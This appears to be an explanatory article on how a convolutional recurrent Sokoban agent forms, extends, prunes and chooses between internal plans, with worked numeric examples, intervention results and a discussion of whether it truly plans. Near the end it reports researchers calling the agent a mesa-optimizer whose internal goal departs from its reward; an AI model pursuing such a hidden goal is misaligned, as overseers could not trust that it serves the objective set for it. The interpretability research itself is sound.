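Some path channels are short-term and mostly cover the next ten moves, while others are long-term and cover moves further off. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then appears in the short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' definition of box push direction covers only the next push off a square, so their labels leave out the later one.

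### Extending a path over four squares

A path starts where the encoder's filters detect a box or a target. Taufeeque and colleagues found that filters they call plan extension kernels then copy activity from a square to its neighbour in the same channel. Forward kernels extend the path in the direction of the push, and backward kernels extend it in the opposite direction. Other filters link channels for different directions, which lets a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it.

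Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 5, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The numbers here are illustrative. Each kernel passes on 0.8 of the neighbour's value, the starting signals are 1, and no value can exceed 1. With only the forward kernel and the signal from the box, the "box right" channel fills up like this:

| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
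|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The target also gives a starting signal at square 4, the last square the box has to leave. With both kernels active, the two ends grow towards each other:

| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
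| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the third update, square 2 receives 0.8 × 1 from the left and 0.8 × 0.8 from the right, for a total of 1.44, which is capped at 1. The path is complete one update sooner and doesn't fade. In the real network, three layers and three ticks give nine such updates for every move.

If a wall on square 3 holds the channel there at -1, square 2 receives 0.8 from the box and -0.8 from the wall, so the planned push into the wall disappears. Taufeeque and colleagues found this kind of pruning in the trained agent. Its output gate $o$ uses $\tanh$ instead of the usual $\sigma$, so it can be negative, and it is strongly negative on wall squares. The same kernels that build a path carry the negative value back along it until another route becomes stronger. Other negative signals stop a path from running past its target.

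### How the network settles competing paths

If a box can reach a target by going down then right, or right then down, both paths are active at first. The filters between short-term channels for different directions are mostly negative, so a strong "down" value at the box's square lowers the "right" value there, and the weaker path soon fades. When the researchers set the filters between the two channels to zero, both paths stayed active.

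Short paths usually win this competition, but only because they connect sooner; the number of pushes has no separate effect. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each had two squares left to fill, the longer one won, apparently because it was extending in a straight line and arrived with higher activity. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one two, the shorter one won.

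### Tests of this account

The first test removed what the path channels carry over from one step to the next. The researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current image and the other channels, which is gentler than holding the channel at zero throughout. On levels of medium difficulty, resetting all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Resetting the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

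They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted how often it did over 10,000 recorded steps:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | 98.9 to 99.7% |
| Box-move channels | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for box moves | 82.5% |
| Agent-move channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for agent moves | 20.7% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap for agent moves supports this, but the gap for box moves is only about 4 points, and each figure has a margin of more than 2 points.

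To test the explanation of pruning, the researchers found cases in 512 levels where a planned square lost more than half its activity next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative when paths compete, which may explain the lower figure.

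Four other agents, trained from different random initial weights, also developed path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. Channels with the same role have different numbers in different agents, as GRU units do, so the researchers matched channels by what they predict.

### The 40 by 40 level

The best evidence that the account describes the weights correctly may be that it helped fix one of the agent's failures. The agent trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Its last layers accept no other size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced them with a small probe that picks the next action. One of their test levels requires the agent to abandon a dead end and try another route. The agent solved this level at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. On the 40 by 40 version, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, so its two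 ends never met.

If each square passes on less than it receives, slightly stronger filters should carry the plan further. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the filters that update the memory by 1.2, without retraining, and the agent solved the 40 by 40 level. With the illustrative factor of 0.8 per square, the signal for a path extending one way would fall to 0.11 of its initial strength after ten squares. Multiplying that factor by 1.2 raises it to 0.96, which would leave 0.66 after the same distance.

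A multiplier of 1.4 would raise the illustrative factor to 1.12, so values would grow with distance until they hit their limit. The paper is inconsistent about what happened at 1.4. According to the main text, this multiplier worked. According to the appendix, 1.2 worked, while at 1.4 a plan got stuck in a loop and the activity elsewhere became chaotic. On much larger levels, the plan faded again even with the stronger filters.

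### Planning or a learned heuristic

Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They deliberately omit the usual requirement that the agent have an explicit model of the environment. Taufeeque and colleagues list what a search algorithm needs: a way to represent states, a model of which state follows from each action, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing between plans.

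The agent forms plans and acts on them, since the decoded arrows link boxes to targets and changing the arrows changes the agent's route. It also adapts its plans to situations outside training. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route around it, and it still formed plans in levels with five or six boxes.

The argument is weakest on evaluation. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation from examples in which a good route replaces a bad one. The kernels provide a mechanism for this when a wall blocks the path. But checking whether a path is open requires much less than predicting the whole board after a series of pushes, and neither study reports finding a future board in the network's memory. The process could also be described as a learned heuristic in which activity spreads from boxes and targets, obstacles cancel it, and the network selects the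 first complete path. Extra ticks would help such a heuristic too, since activity needs time to spread.

When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in some levels but not in others. In levels without the agent's character, the network sometimes formed a plan and then lost it many steps later, and Bush and colleagues can't explain why. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. They also don't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes.

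A fixed rule that spreads activity can still be a search. The network evaluates more than one route and discards those that fail before it moves. "Planning" seems a fair word for this under the looser definition, but the evidence doesn't show that the network searches through future board positions as a chess program does.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. They point out that the reward penalises every step, while the path channels don't represent a plan's length. The experiment with the two half-built paths supports this difference between the reward and the agent's internal goal, but it may equally mean that the network has no single internal goal and uses the first path that connects.

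Three papers from 2026 build on the design and the findings. *Looped Actor* presents an agent that also repeats a block of layers before acting, but varies the number of repeats with the situation. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simpler recurrent network for the same purpose. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* breaks the Sokoban findings into separate claims to check, for example that a plan improves over internal updates and that the agent revises a route that won't work. This list is useful for studying other agents, since some of the claims may hold for them and others may not.

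### What carries over to agents with a camera

The studies of GRU agents don't explain how the weights turn one memory state into the next. A GRU with 128 units has a separate weight for every pair of units in each of its three hidden-state matrices, and the arrangement of the weights doesn't show what each one does. In the Sokoban agent, nine weights between two channels can be read as "extend this path one square to the right", and this reading applies to every square of every level, including levels the researchers never recorded.

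A ConvLSTM can extend a path across a Sokoban board because each square stays at the same position in the image throughout the game. In a camera image, each position shows a different part of the room after every turn, so a ConvLSTM that had stored "go this way" at one position would have to shift that memory by the right amount each time. When the agent walks forwards, near objects move across the image more than far ones, so the shift would also have to depend on distance. In effect, the agent would have to build its own frame of reference before its filters could extend a path from place to place.

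Memory also serves a different purpose in Sokoban agents than in camera agents. A Sokoban agent can always see the whole board, so it could in principle recompute its plan from the current image, and memory mainly lets it avoid doing so. A camera agent has to remember things it can no longer see, and neither study tested this use of memory.

Recurrence may not be necessary for plans of this kind. Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent with 24 blocks of convolutional layers and no memory. It formed similar plans from block to block within a single step, and the researchers could steer it by changing those plans, though they had to make the added vectors four times as large.

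The result was weaker when Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) agent on a small version of Pac-Man, also seen from above, in which ghosts chase the agent through a maze. They found little sign of the agent approach direction. Limiting this concept to the next 16 steps worked better, but the scores were still fairly low. They think the agent plans towards a nearby pill or ghost rather than to the end of the episode.

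The procedure should transfer more easily than the findings. A researcher could probe a camera agent for future moves, follow the predictions over several steps, and then change them. For a GRU, the probe would need the whole hidden state as input. The closest match to Sokoban would be a robot that converts its camera images into an overhead map and passes that map to a ConvLSTM. The researcher would first need to check that the map stays aligned with the building as the robot moves, since an error in the robot's estimated position would shift every planned path.
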